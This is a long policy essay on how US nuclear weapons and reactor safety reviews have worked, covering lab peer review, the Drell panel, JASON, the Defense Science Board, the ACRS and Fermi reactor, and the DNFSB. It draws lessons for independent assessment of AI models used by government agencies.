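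The committee called the laboratories' peer review "healthy and robust". It worried mainly that insiders may be too close to a technology to notice subtle weaknesses. Sandia, which has no full counterpart in the United States, only occasionally brought outside experts into reviews of its components. Los Alamos and Livermore had no written guidance on when to hold most kinds of review or what to do with the findings.

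The evidence that the reviews catch mistakes was weaker than the verdict suggests. The National Academies found few cases in which a review had led to a major change of course, and no clear case in which one had missed a problem. The committee thought this was because the designers are usually right and tend to find their own errors while preparing for a review. That is plausible, but nobody has exploded an American nuclear weapon since 1992, so an error that both the designers and the reviewers missed might never be discovered. The lack of known misses is stronger evidence at Sandia, which can test most of what it makes.

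Paul Peercy, who co-chaired the committee, described its work at a hearing published as the House Armed Services Committee's *National Academies Study on Peer Review and Design Competition* (2016). He traced the growth of review between laboratories partly to Livermore's embarrassment when its first three nuclear tests failed. He also said that the two laboratories' models produce different results. This makes the cross-review useful, because when the results differ, at least one model must be wrong. The committee warned in its report that the laboratories could lose this advantage as staff move between them and officials encourage them to share computer codes. If both laboratories used the same mistaken model of plutonium, their results would agree but be wrong.

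The study had some limits. The NNSA supported it, although Peercy said the agency went out of its way to provide information. Some expert reviewers of the draft did not fully support its conclusions. The disagreement Peercy described was mainly about whether the laboratories need to practise designing new weapons, which was another of the committee's subjects.

### Sandia's warnings and the bomber missile

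The system's worst known failure was a failure to act on risks it had already identified. After the 1968 limits came in, Stan Spray, a Sandia supervisor, led a study of how weapons behave in accidents. In the early to mid-1970s, the study grew into a review of the whole stockpile with the government's energy agency. The review concluded that officials could make the stockpile safer by modifying or retiring some weapons. Sandia already had its new safety design, and the Air Force received the first bomb to use it in 1977.

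A presidential task group complained in 1985 that the government had known since 1973 how to improve the older weapons but had not begun until 1984. A 1988 review warned that the chance of an accident would stay "unacceptably high" until officials dealt with the outstanding problems.

The SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried while on alert, caused the most concern. Its warhead lacked the new safety design. A fire while the crew practised starting the engines, or another aircraft crashing into a parked bomber, could have scattered plutonium or possibly caused a nuclear explosion. People had repeatedly raised concerns about the missile since 1974. In May 1990 Energy Department officials told the Senate that all the weapons were now safe, but testimony from the three laboratory directors undercut that claim, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited*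 (1990). The Secretary of Defense took the missile off alert the next month.

The Drell panel gave several reasons for such delays. The Pentagon and the Energy Department had put new weapons first and kept old ones, expecting to replace them. For more than three years, the Energy Department's top nuclear weapons post was vacant or held by an acting official. The committees that should have pressed for changes belonged largely to the services that would have had to give up the weapons. The panel did, however, praise the rapid repair of some nuclear artillery shells.

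The panel noted that the decision to take the SRAM-A off alert came after the problem was made public. The timing suggests that disclosure mattered, though it is hard to say what would have happened without it. If it did matter, the missile might have stayed on alert under a secret assessment with no route to Congress or the public.

### The Drell panel and the Trident warhead

In June 1990 the House Armed Services Committee, joined by its Senate counterpart, asked for an independent review. The panel's members were Drell, of Stanford University; John Foster, a former director of Livermore; and the physicist Charles Townes, of the University of California, Berkeley. The Secretary of Energy promised full cooperation. The panel received secret briefings and visited a Trident submarine base in Georgia and a bomber base in North Dakota, but had no time to see the Army's weapons in the field.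 It reported in December and put its assessment of individual weapons in a classified section.

The public part reported that at the start of 1990 only 52% of the stockpile had Sandia's modern protection against accidental firing, and only 25% had insensitive high explosive, which is much less likely to go off in a crash or fire. In the previous three years, better computers had made three-dimensional simulations possible, and these showed that some warheads had a higher risk of accidental nuclear explosion than the laboratories had believed.

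The new Trident II missile and its W88 warhead showed why the panel needed to consider design and operations together. The warheads contain conventional rather than insensitive explosive, and they sit in a ring around the third-stage motor, whose propellant can detonate. If someone dropped a missile while loading it into a submarine, the motor might explode and drive fragments into the warheads, which could spread plutonium or possibly cause a nuclear explosion. The laboratories knew how the explosive responds to a blow, but the loading danger existed only because the Navy attached the warheads before, rather than after, lowering the missile into the submarine.

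The designers had decided in 1983, for military reasons, not to use insensitive explosive. It is heavier for the same energy, so using it would have meant carrying seven warheads instead of eight, giving up perhaps 10% of the range, or accepting somewhat smaller explosions. Officials thought the extra safety was insignificant because submarines are so isolated. A safer propellant in the third stage would have reduced the range by less than 4%.

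The panel found that nobody had enough data for a credible analysis of whether the W88 warhead and its missile met modern standards. It did not declare the W88 unsafe, but it asked for a national policy review to decide whether to continue production or redesign the warhead and missile. The panel had clearances and cooperation, but the test results it needed did not exist. A panel on AI could face the same problem if an agency had never recorded how its model failed.

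Foster's background and the panel's advice are also reasons for some caution. The panel urged the government to fund safety research at the weapons laboratories, one of which Foster had run, though it said this did not require a larger total programme. But people with less experience of nuclear weapons would probably have struggled to reach useful conclusions in six months.

The panel's advice had mixed results. GAO's 2007 list of the stockpile includes the W88, which Livermore was still assessing in 2020, but not the SRAM-A's warhead. Later in the 1990s, the Los Alamos Study Group, a critic of the laboratories, judged in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* that most of the panel's concerns had been resolved, partly by retiring weapons. The group accepted that the weapons the United States planned to keep were fully protected against accidental nuclear explosion, although some risk of scattering plutonium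 would always remain.

The panel had less success in limiting the users' influence. It wanted the Energy Department to chair the Nuclear Weapons Council, the senior joint body, whenever the council discussed safety. The Pentagon held two of the council's three seats in 1990 and four of five, including the chair, by 2007. The panel also proposed permanent red teams from both departments, which would examine military operations as well as designs and could take disputes to the two Secretaries. The red teams that Congress later required for the annual assessment come only from the laboratories and report to the laboratory directors.

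### Where the comparison with AI fails

Nuclear weapons change slowly (the W88 dates from design choices made in 1983), so the yearly assessment is quick enough even though GAO found that it takes about 14 months. The NNSA's testers moved from one Claude model to the next in less than a year, so an AI assessment that took 14 months might describe a model the agency no longer used. An equivalent of the stockpile-to-target sequence would last longer, because an agency's missions and documents change less often than its models, but testers would have to repeat their work with each new model.

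The weapons laboratories also work for the government, which pays for their research and can order them to examine each other's designs. If a laboratory finds a fault, it may receive money to fix it. The NNSA has had to tell the laboratories not to use their technical reports to argue for particular upgrades or facilities. An AI developer, by contrast, may lose a customer if it reports a fault, and it would hardly want to give its model's weights to a competitor for review.

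The physical laws that govern a warhead stay the same as its plutonium ages, and the laboratories can check their models against the results of old nuclear tests. The three-dimensional simulations still produced surprises, but no comparable theory predicts which unfamiliar documents an AI model will misread. An AI model may also face an adversary who studies it for weak points, unlike a weapon exposed to a fire.

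The consequences of failure are also simpler for a warhead than for an AI model. Everyone agrees that an accidental nuclear explosion is intolerable, so one limit can apply to every weapon. An agency would need a different limit for each use of an AI model.

AI is easier to test than a warhead in one respect, because a developer can give a model three million prompts, while nobody can put a warhead through that many accidents. The difficulty is making the prompts resemble the agency's real work.

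Sandia's method of combining barriers would be harder to apply to AI, because the barriers would be harder to make independent. Suppose a model makes a serious error in one task in 1,000, and an analyst who checks its work normally misses one error in 1,000. If the analyst caught the model's errors as reliably as any others, one task in a million would go wrong. But a model's errors are often fluent and plausible, and if the analyst misses a fifth of them, one task in 5,000 will go wrong, 200 times as many.

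## Standing panels of cleared scientists

Most of the scientists who assess US warheads work for the laboratories that design them. For outside opinions, the government has also kept standing panels of scientists with clearances, whom it can consult on secret work year after year. The General Advisory Committee counselled the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made the early bombs. JASON, a group of academics, answers technical questions for many agencies. The Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon from 1956 until 2026. All three could see secrets, but the officials they advised controlled them to very different degrees:

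| | General Advisory Committee | JASON | Defense Science Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the members | The President | The existing members | The Secretary of Defense |
| Who paid | The commission | Agencies that wanted studies, mostly through a Pentagon contract | The Pentagon |
| Who set the questions | Mainly the commission | At first mainly the members, later the agencies and members together | Mainly Pentagon leaders |
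| Who could end the work | Congress | The Pentagon office that held the contract, unless another agency stepped in | The Secretary |

### The hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer's clearance

Congress created the General Advisory Committee in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, so the Atomic Energy Commission could not abolish it. Its chairman was Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run Los Alamos during the war. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the commission asked the committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super".

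Eight of the nine members of the General Advisory Committee met for two days. They heard from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Atomic Energy Commission's intelligence staff and other officers, so they knew what the armed forces wanted as well as what was physically possible. The committee's report favoured making more bomb material and more tactical weapons, but no member would endorse a crash programme for the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb (General Advisory Committee, 1949). The members thought an "imaginative and concerted attack" on the problem had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They warned that only a full test could show whether a design worked, and that the bomb's power would be limited only by the size of what could carry it.

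Six members, including Oppenheimer, added that the bomb "should never be produced", because it might become a weapon of genocide. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. Both statements were annexes, which Oppenheimer described as attached to the report but not part of it. A reader could therefore reject the moral argument and still accept the technical one.

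The commission told the President that it could not resolve the question itself and enclosed the committee's advice, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. In January 1950, President Truman ordered the work to continue. Oppenheimer changed his position after Edward Teller's work in 1951 showed how to build the bomb, according to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952.

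The technical forecast was therefore sound, but the advice not to build the hydrogen bomb is harder to judge. Herbert York, the first director of Livermore, had access to much of the later history and concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically correct. The majority had doubted that the Soviet Union would have a hydrogen bomb within a decade, and it tested one in 1955. But they had also argued that American atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation if the Soviet Union did get one.

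Oppenheimer left the committee in 1952 but remained a consultant to the commission, which suspended his clearance in December 1953. At a hearing the next spring, the commission's lawyer read the majority's annex back to him, using advice he had given in confidence, at the commission's request, as evidence against him. Asked whether the annex had opposed only a crash programme, Oppenheimer replied, "No. It opposed the program," according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*.

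The hearing board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring the clearance. In June 1954 the commissioners agreed by four to one. The majority cited his character and associations, and said they were not relying on his views about the hydrogen bomb. Historians still argue over how far to believe them. (The Secretary of Energy vacated the decision in 2022, calling the process flawed.)

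The Atomic Energy Commission ruled against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance one day before his consulting contract expired, so it could have stopped asking for his advice without the ruling. Withdrawing a clearance also prevents a critic from seeing new evidence, and the critic cannot defend the original advice in public because the old evidence is still secret. American courts seldom review the merits of such decisions. Other panel members see this and may soften their next report even if nobody threatens them. A company engineer on an AI panel would have even more at stake, because losing a clearance could also mean losing the job of supporting the company's models on classified networks.

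### How JASON works

JASON protects itself by choosing its own members. About 20 physicists founded the group in January 1960 (Finkbeiner, 2011, *JASON past, present, and future*). Its managers invite new members, who may stay as long as they like unless the managers ask them to leave. The head who took over in 2011 had been a member for 14 years, and more than half the members had been there longer. When an agency consults JASON about an old programme, the members may remember it better than the agency's own staff do.

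JASON's members, then 30 to 40 academics with Top Secret clearances, met for six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California. Five to ten agencies sent them questions, which had to be specific and answerable. The scientists heard briefings, argued, calculated and wrote reports, half to three-quarters of which were classified. They gave technical advice but declined to advise on policy. In 2004 JASON paid them $850 a day, about a tenth of what industry might have offered. They could return to their university posts if a sponsor disliked their answer.

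JASON once had more control over what it studied. In the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, gave it a block of money each year, and the members picked their topics after a round of briefings. Deitchman, who worked for the institute that then supported JASON, says in *An Insider's Account* that he never knew the Pentagon to turn down a topic. By 2011 agencies were paying for individual studies, and the incoming head told Finkbeiner that JASON operated "on billable hours". The members could still refuse work, and had more requests than they could accept, but a panel paid by the study has trouble examining a question that no agency wants to ask.

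Finkbeiner found JASON's influence hard to measure, because the group did not track what happened to its studies and most of them went into classified programmes. Officials would discuss that influence only in general terms or with hypothetical examples. Finkbeiner gives one real case, an electric gun for the army, which the Pentagon cancelled after JASON found that making it small enough for a tank would take too many unlikely breakthroughs.

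### Nuclear weapons in Vietnam

During a summer study, probably in 1966, some members heard that officials were talking about using small nuclear weapons in Vietnam. Four of them spent a combined three months studying the idea. Their report, *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (Dyson, Gomer and colleagues, 1967), examined what the weapons could do to the enemy and then what similar weapons could do to American forces.

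The study first examined war games in which nuclear weapons had looked effective, with each strike causing about 100 casualties on average in two of them. The games put large forces into intense battles within days, which gave the bombers good targets, but the real enemy moved in small groups under trees. The four scientists also considered blocking jungle trails by knocking down the forest. They guessed that 50,000 men could reopen a good part of the trails in a month or two, and a second strike would do little because "a tree can only be blown down once". One nuclear weapon was equivalent to about 12 ordinary bombing sorties, so a nuclear version of the air campaign against North Vietnam would have needed some 3,000 weapons a year.

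American forces were crowded into 14 bases. If the Soviet Union supplied guerrillas with about 100 nuclear weapons, a coordinated guerrilla attack could essentially destroy the American ability to fight. The study concluded that the modest advantages of using nuclear weapons were not worth the risk of nuclear retaliation. This was close to a joint assessment, since the scientists combined the physics of the weapons with secret information about bases, targets and tactics.

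The report's effect is uncertain. Deitchman heard no more talk of nuclear weapons after he returned to the Pentagon that autumn, and inferred that the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, had stopped it. But his interviewer pointed out that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked for nuclear options in February 1968, during the North Vietnamese siege of the Marine base at Khe Sanh. Steven Weinberg, who co-wrote the report, wrote for the Nautilus Institute that he never learned whether it had any effect, or whether anyone had seriously planned to use the weapons.

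Weinberg also admitted that the conclusions were "pretty much what we expected from the beginning", and that he would not have helped to write the report otherwise. He insisted that the analysis was honest, and the published reasoning is detailed enough for critics to test. A panel that chooses its own members and topics is free from its client's preferences, but it can still have strong preferences of its own.

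### The sensor barrier

JASON's larger 1966 project did lead to action. McNamara had lost faith in bombing North Vietnam and wanted another way to stop men and supplies from moving south. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), 47 members and 20 analysts told him in August that the bombing had had "no measurable direct effect" on the enemy's ability to fight in the South. They proposed a barrier of mines and sensors, with aircraft to attack whatever the sensors detected.

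The Joint Chiefs and the senior commanders in the Pacific had already opposed a barrier. McNamara sent them the study but appointed a general to build the system before they had replied. In McNamara, in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, the estimated cost was about $1 billion. Deitchman recalled, nearly 40 years later, that the scientists had given the barrier about a one in twenty chance of success. If *V* is the value of success, *C* the cost and *p* the chance of success, the gamble is worth taking on average when:

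V > C/p = $1 billion/0.05 = $20 billion

McNamara may well have thought that a way out of the war was worth that much. When a project with a 5% chance of success fails, the failure is hardly evidence against the people who gave the odds. The scientists' timetable is easier to criticise. They thought the military could perhaps install the system in about a year from available or nearly available parts, but the sensors and much of the other equipment needed more development.

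The Pentagon cancelled the Vietnamese part of the barrier in March 1969. By then the barrier's sensors had helped the Marines at Khe Sanh find the troops besieging them. In Laos the Air Force used some 20,000 sensors to direct attacks on trucks, and reported destroying or damaging 20,000 trucks in the dry season of 1970–71, more than the US embassy believed existed in all of North Vietnam. Intelligence agencies arbitrarily discounted the pilots' claims by 75%, though an Air Force historian later found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam had imported. The enemy also adapted, for instance by hanging buckets of urine in trees to fool sensors that detected people by smell.

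JASON had influence here because its idea suited the man who received it. Its criticism of the bombing was less welcome to McNamara's assistant John McNaughton. Deitchman recalled that when McNaughton learned the data were too poor to show whether the strategy was working, he concluded that the study had failed.

### Nuclear tests and ageing plutonium

In 1995 a JASON group led by Sidney Drell, who had chaired the safety panel of 1990, judged that the United States could keep confidence in its nuclear weapons without exploding any. Finkbeiner writes that this allowed President Clinton to sign the treaty banning nuclear tests. That may credit JASON with too much, since Clinton also had assurances from the directors of the weapons laboratories. But those directors depended on the government for money and had a programme to defend, so an outside group's agreement made their assurances more credible.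 (The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.)

In 2006 JASON reviewed the weapons laboratories' research on how plutonium ages. Officials had assumed that a warhead's plutonium core would last at least 45 to 60 years. JASON agreed with the laboratories that most types of core would last at least 100 years, which weakened one argument for replacing them soon. Finkbeiner reports that another JASON study of the stockpile helped defeat the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new design that the George W. Bush administration wanted.

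By April 2019 the NNSA was planning another JASON study of ageing, according to *Pentagon Cans JASON Even as Group Works Three Studies for NNSA* (Leone, 2019). In its later letter, JASON warned that research on ageing had not had enough priority over the previous decade, and urged the government to resume making cores as quickly as possible. The reassuring answer of 2006 may have made the research look less urgent. No nuclear explosion has tested either of JASON's main findings, and the same is true of the laboratories' own peer review.

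### Two attempts to end JASON

Late in 2001 DARPA told JASON to admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. JASON decided that they did not meet its standards and refused. DARPA then cancelled its $1.5 million contract. Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002) reports that DARPA thought the group was too dominated by physicists and too slow to adjust to the world after the Cold War. Several JASON members thought DARPA wanted some control over the group's agenda.

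DARPA's complaint had some merit, since half of JASON's members were still physicists nine years later, even after a long effort to recruit others. But if DARPA had won, every later sponsor would have known that it could bargain over JASON's membership.

Other agencies paid JASON through the same contract, so the cancellation threatened much more than DARPA's own studies. Members and their friends appealed to the Pentagon, and the Secretary's office asked the official above DARPA whether JASON was worth keeping. That official's office took over from DARPA. Its new contract with JASON, signed on 10 May 2002, was worth $3.3 million, according to Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002).

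The same weakness nearly ended JASON in 2019. Any agency could order a JASON study under the Pentagon's umbrella contract with MITRE, a non-profit company that handles JASON's administration. *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019) describes how the Pentagon sought bids for a new five-year contract, then dropped the plan two days before the old one expired and offered to pay for a single study instead. The Pentagon said this made "economic sense", according to Inside Defense, which put the cost at about $35 million over five years. Aftergood gave another explanation, telling WAMC, a public radio station, that JASON had been offering "the opposite of cheerleading". There is little public evidence for either explanation.

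This time another client kept the group going. In June the NNSA gave MITRE $5 million for three JASON studies over eight months, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019). Congress then told the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with JASON, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2019) reported. The Pentagon requested no money for it in the 2021 budget, so the House added $3 million, according to FAS. In March 2021 the Pentagon signed another umbrella contract, worth up to $47 million.

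JASON was still working in 2026. HigherGov (2026), a database of government contracts, lists an order for its support from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, which had cut JASON off in 2019. The order is worth up to $7.0 million and runs from March 2026 to the end of February 2027. The umbrella contract was due to expire on 27 August. In May the Pentagon looked for an organisation to run a group of about 70 scholars under a successor contract, according to HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*. It planned to consider only university-affiliated and federally funded research centres because of "the need for unbiased research". It is unclear whether the Pentagon has awarded the successor contract.

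The notice also shows what support a cleared panel needs. Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026) lists an accredited secure facility, classified document control, and staff to manage clearances that extend to special access programmes. An AI panel without such support could spend its first year arranging a secure place to meet.

### The Defense Science Board and the Federal Advisory Committee Act

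The Pentagon established the Defense Science Board in 1956, on the advice of a commission on government reform. The Secretary of Defense appointed the members, many of whom came from the defence industry. They brought practical knowledge of how companies develop weapons, which JASON's professors often lacked, but some members' employers could gain or lose from the board's advice.

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 to address such conflicts and secret lobbying by advisers in general. The Act applies to most groups that a federal agency sets up or uses to obtain collective advice. Each group needs a charter, which lapses after two years unless the agency renews it. Its members' views must be fairly balanced, and the agency must guard against undue influence by special interests or the appointing official. A federal employee approves the agenda, attends every meeting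 and can adjourn it. The agency must announce meetings in advance, normally admit the public, and keep minutes.

A panel can still discuss secrets if the agency first determines in writing that the meeting will cover a subject the law exempts, such as classified information. The agency must still announce the meeting. For example, the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* announced a three-day closed meeting in Huntsville, Alabama, in May 2026. Outsiders can learn that a panel met and who its members are without learning what it heard.

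Critics can also sue under the Act. In 2025 five scientists and economists wrote a draft report on climate change for the Secretary of Energy, and two environmental groups sued, arguing that the department had not constituted the panel lawfully. The panel suspended its work. In *Clearing up some misconceptions about the DoE report*, McKitrick (2026), a panel member, found the objection baffling, since Canadian politicians routinely ask hand-picked experts for reports. In November 2026 three watchdog groups sued over a Pentagon panel on future warfare. *Lawsuit says Pentagon's future warfare panel lacks transparency and balance* (Terrill, 2026) reports that they object to defence executives shaping military priorities. An agency that hastily assembled an AI panel, mostly from its own suppliers, could expect similar suits. JASON has avoided these rules because it works through a contractor,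 so the public learns less about it.

The Act does not protect advisers from dismissal. In February 2021 Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin dismissed hundreds of members of the Pentagon's advisory committees, including the Defense Science Board, after the outgoing Trump administration had filled seats with political allies in its last weeks. In April 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth again dismissed the board's members, along with those of other committees. Austin had a reasonable motive, since a new Secretary needs some way to remove such appointees. But members who had done nothing wrong also lost their seats, and a board whose members are dismissed whenever the administration changes will not build up the institutional memory that JASON has.

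In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the board's merger with the Defense Innovation Board, a younger panel with closer links to technology companies. The Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026) attributed delayed results to "indecisive overlapping groups". By May Hegseth had approved 33 appointments to the new board, which the Department of War said would replace competing recommendations with "one voice for innovation". A single recommendation could help an official who must choose a product quickly, but relying on one panel is a poor way to assess risk, because disagreement between two panels is often the first sign that one has made a mistake.

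The Defense Innovation Board's best-known work on AI also shows how easily a client can drop advice. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted the board's proposed ethical principles for AI. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 did not mention them, according to Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026). In September Hegseth went beyond appointing his advisers and made himself chairman of a new board on homeland defence, as Seck reports in *Hegseth to chair Pentagon’s new Homeland Defense advisory board* (2026).

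### The case for client control

A serious argument for letting the client choose its advisers is that officials, who cannot tell a panel everything, will open more files for people they trust. They are also more likely to read the resulting report. McNamara had read and marked up JASON's report before its members briefed him, which impressed Deitchman, who had seen many reports get little attention. Jill Aitoro (2019), the editor of Defense News, argued that JASON's loss would not be worth mourning, because the Pentagon had plenty of other experts and the bigger problem was whether it listened to any of them.

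Some invented numbers show how strong this argument can be. Suppose a programme has 100 flaws. A panel that the client picked sees 90 of them but reports only 45, out of tact or ambition, and the client fixes 60% of those. An independent panel sees 40 and reports them all, and the client fixes 30%. The client therefore fixes 27 flaws with the panel it picked and 12 with the independent one.

But the result assumes that the trusted panel leaves out flaws at random. It is more likely to leave out the ones that would embarrass the agency most, such as one that would force it to withdraw a system it had just bought. If the 12 flaws include one of those and the 27 do not, the independent panel may have prevented more harm.

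Officials can also trust a panel without controlling its membership. One official told Finkbeiner that giving JASON an unworkable technology was "like throwing raw meat to a lion", yet officials kept sending it questions. They decided whether to consult JASON and what to show it, but JASON chose which scientists would answer. By contrast, the President chose the members of the General Advisory Committee, and its chairman had led the work on the first atomic bombs. The committee had all the access it could want in 1949 and still lost the argument.

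However, JASON's way of choosing members would make it harder for the group to assess frontier AI. In 2002 its members were all tenured professors, who would not have seen a developer's internal tests or incident records. A client that asked JASON to admit some people from AI companies would therefore have a better reason than DARPA had in 2002, though those people would be judging their employers' or competitors' products. If JASON refused, it would need another way to get the records, and neither its clearances nor its contract lets it demand them from a company.

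## Nuclear safety boards with legal powers

JASON cannot demand records, and its sponsors can end its contract. Two other American review bodies have a firmer position because Congress wrote their duties into law, though neither can issue orders. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviews nuclear reactors and publishes its reports on civilian ones. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees the sites that make and maintain nuclear weapons, and the Secretary of Energy must respond to its recommendations.

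### The Fermi reactor

The reactor committee began as a panel of outside experts advising the Atomic Energy Commission, which in the 1950s both promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed it. In January 1956 a group of companies led by Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison, applied for a permit to build the Enrico Fermi reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, 29 miles from Detroit. It was a fast breeder, a type that makes at least as much nuclear fuel as it uses, and its coolant was liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water.

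Engineers had little experience with breeder reactors. Experiments on a small government breeder in Idaho had shown that, in some conditions, heating the core could speed up the chain reaction, which would heat the core further. In November 1955, during a deliberately risky test, that reactor's core partly melted within two seconds.

According to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker 1984), the committee wrote to the commission on 6 June 1956 that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to assure it that the Fermi reactor would be safe at that site. The committee wanted proof that the dangerous heating effect could not occur in this design. It also worried that molten fuel might collect into a critical mass, enough fuel in one place to restart the chain reaction, and that the resulting burst of energy might break open the containment building.

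The members wrote that it was "impossible to say" whether research would settle these questions in time. Harvey Brooks, the Harvard professor who led the committee's work on breeders, put his own confidence at about 95% and that of some colleagues as low as 50%, but the letter did not show this range of opinion.

Brooks soon added a doubt that he thought the committee had not stressed enough. New technologies always produce surprises, he wrote, and many are "matters of apparently trivial detail" that can still seriously affect safety. Experiments could answer the questions people had already thought of, but the engineers needed to build and run a prototype to find the others.

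### The withheld letter

On 28 June the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee that he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August, although the commission had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The next day Thomas Murray, a commissioner who often clashed with Strauss, read the committee's conclusions to the same subcommittee.

Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, demanded the whole letter. The commission sent it but asked him to keep it "administratively confidential", and the Joint Committee sent it back. The commission refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy, arguing that advice from its staff and committees would lose much of its value if outsiders could read it. But the commissioners learned in October that Harold Price, the head of licensing, had given the company a copy in mid-June. The company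 could therefore answer the committee's criticisms before the people living near the site could read them.

The commissioners voted three to one on 1 August for a conditional permit. Their staff agreed with the committee about the known problems and accepted that solving them could take longer than the company planned, but were more optimistic that they could be solved. Under the permit, the company had to solve the problems before the commission would grant a separate licence to operate the reactor. The decision was defensible, and the committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, told his colleagues he did not think the commission had gone against their advice. The secrecy probably did the commission more harm than the decision. Anderson accused it of "star chamber" proceedings, three trade unions challenged the permit, and in October the commission released the letter and admitted that asking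 for confidentiality had been a mistake.

The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961, ruling that the commission could leave its final judgement on safety until it decided on the operating licence. Justice William Douglas dissented. Once "millions have been invested", he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". An agency that reorganised its work around an AI model before anyone had assessed it would create similar momentum.

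Anderson introduced a bill in March 1957, and later that year Congress made the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards a statutory body of up to 15 members. The committee had to review every application for a power or test reactor and publish its report, except for any classified parts. The commission still appointed the members. In November the committee sent the commission a report under the amended Act, *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)* (1957), on a test reactor in Ohio.

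Price had warned that publication would make safety reports less candid, and Willard Libby, one of the commissioners, feared that good experts would refuse to serve if the public could learn their individual positions. Most committee members also opposed routine release. The committee's later letters partly meet these concerns by giving a single collective view signed by the chairman, but this also conceals the sort of disagreement that Brooks had described.

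### The fuel melt of 1966

By October 1962, new data had removed the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' earlier reservations, according to its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962). Researchers had studied the heating effect and the containment, and fast reactors in Britain and the Soviet Union had run for some time. In November 1964 the committee approved operation at up to 200 megawatts of heat.

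On 5 October 1966, with the reactor at about 30% of full power, radiation alarms went off and the operators shut it down. Two fuel assemblies had partly melted because an obstruction had blocked 97% of their coolant flow, according to Touran (2022). The obstruction was a loose piece of zirconium that had come off one of the guides at the bottom of the reactor. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* explains that these guides would spread out falling molten fuel to make a critical mass less likely. The designers had added the zirconium, which has a high melting point, to protect the guides from the heat in a meltdown.

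No elevated radiation escaped and nobody was hurt, according to Michigan News Source, which cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the civilian regulator that later took over licensing.

| Doubt in 1956 | What happened in 1966 |
|---|---|
| Heating the core might speed up the chain reaction | This did not cause the melt |
| Molten fuel might form a critical mass | Some fuel melted, but it did not form one |
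| An accident might break the containment | The containment held, but the accident was too small to test it severely |
| Without a prototype, trivial details might produce dangerous surprises (Brooks) | A loose piece of metal blocked the coolant |

The accident did not confirm the specific doubts in the committee's letter, but it matched Brooks's more general warning almost exactly. It also counts against the committee's record, since the members had approved full power two years earlier. They would have struggled to foresee from design documents that this piece would break off. The operators had a better chance of catching the problem. Workers had detected abnormally high sodium temperatures above some fuel assemblies in June and August, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*.

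The company fitted guards to keep the inlets clear and a new monitor to detect damaged fuel. In its *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards agreed to a restart for a limited demonstration but suggested that longer operation might need a more general review. The reactor closed for good in 1972.

Assessors of an AI model can resolve every failure mode on their list and still miss an important one that isn't on it. It would therefore be useful to try the model on an agency's less important work, as an equivalent of Brooks's prototype. Someone would also need to watch for odd results during the trial and stop it if necessary.

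### Closed reviews of naval reactors

The committee also advises on classified reactor designs. The Navy's propulsion reactors do not need a licence from the civilian regulator, but the Navy has customarily sent its designs to the committee and the regulator's staff for review. Committee members with clearances study the designs in closed meetings and give their views, which the Navy is free to reject.

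The committee's review of Navy reactor designs resembles a joint assessment in some ways. The Navy and its contractors know the design and how a ship will use it, while the committee's members know what has gone wrong in many other reactors. The Navy gets a second opinion without giving civilians control over its ships. But outsiders cannot tell how often the committee has found a serious problem or how often the Navy has followed its advice. The review also depends on the Navy's goodwill, because if the Navy stopped sending designs, the committee would have no licence application to review and no public report in which to object.

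### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

Congress gave reviewers of the nuclear weapons sites stronger rights when it created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988. The President nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. They must be civilian experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same political party.

The board oversees the places where people handle nuclear material, such as the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and take apart nuclear weapons. It does not oversee the design of warheads, which the weapons laboratories assess. The law requires the Secretary of Energy to give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, staff and information it considers necessary. The Secretary may refuse access only to an individual who lacks the right clearance or does not need the access for official duties.

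Normally the agency that holds a secret decides who needs to know it. Here Congress gave most of that decision to the reviewer. If an AI panel had the same right, an agency could not withhold information about how a model had failed just by deciding that the panel did not need to know.

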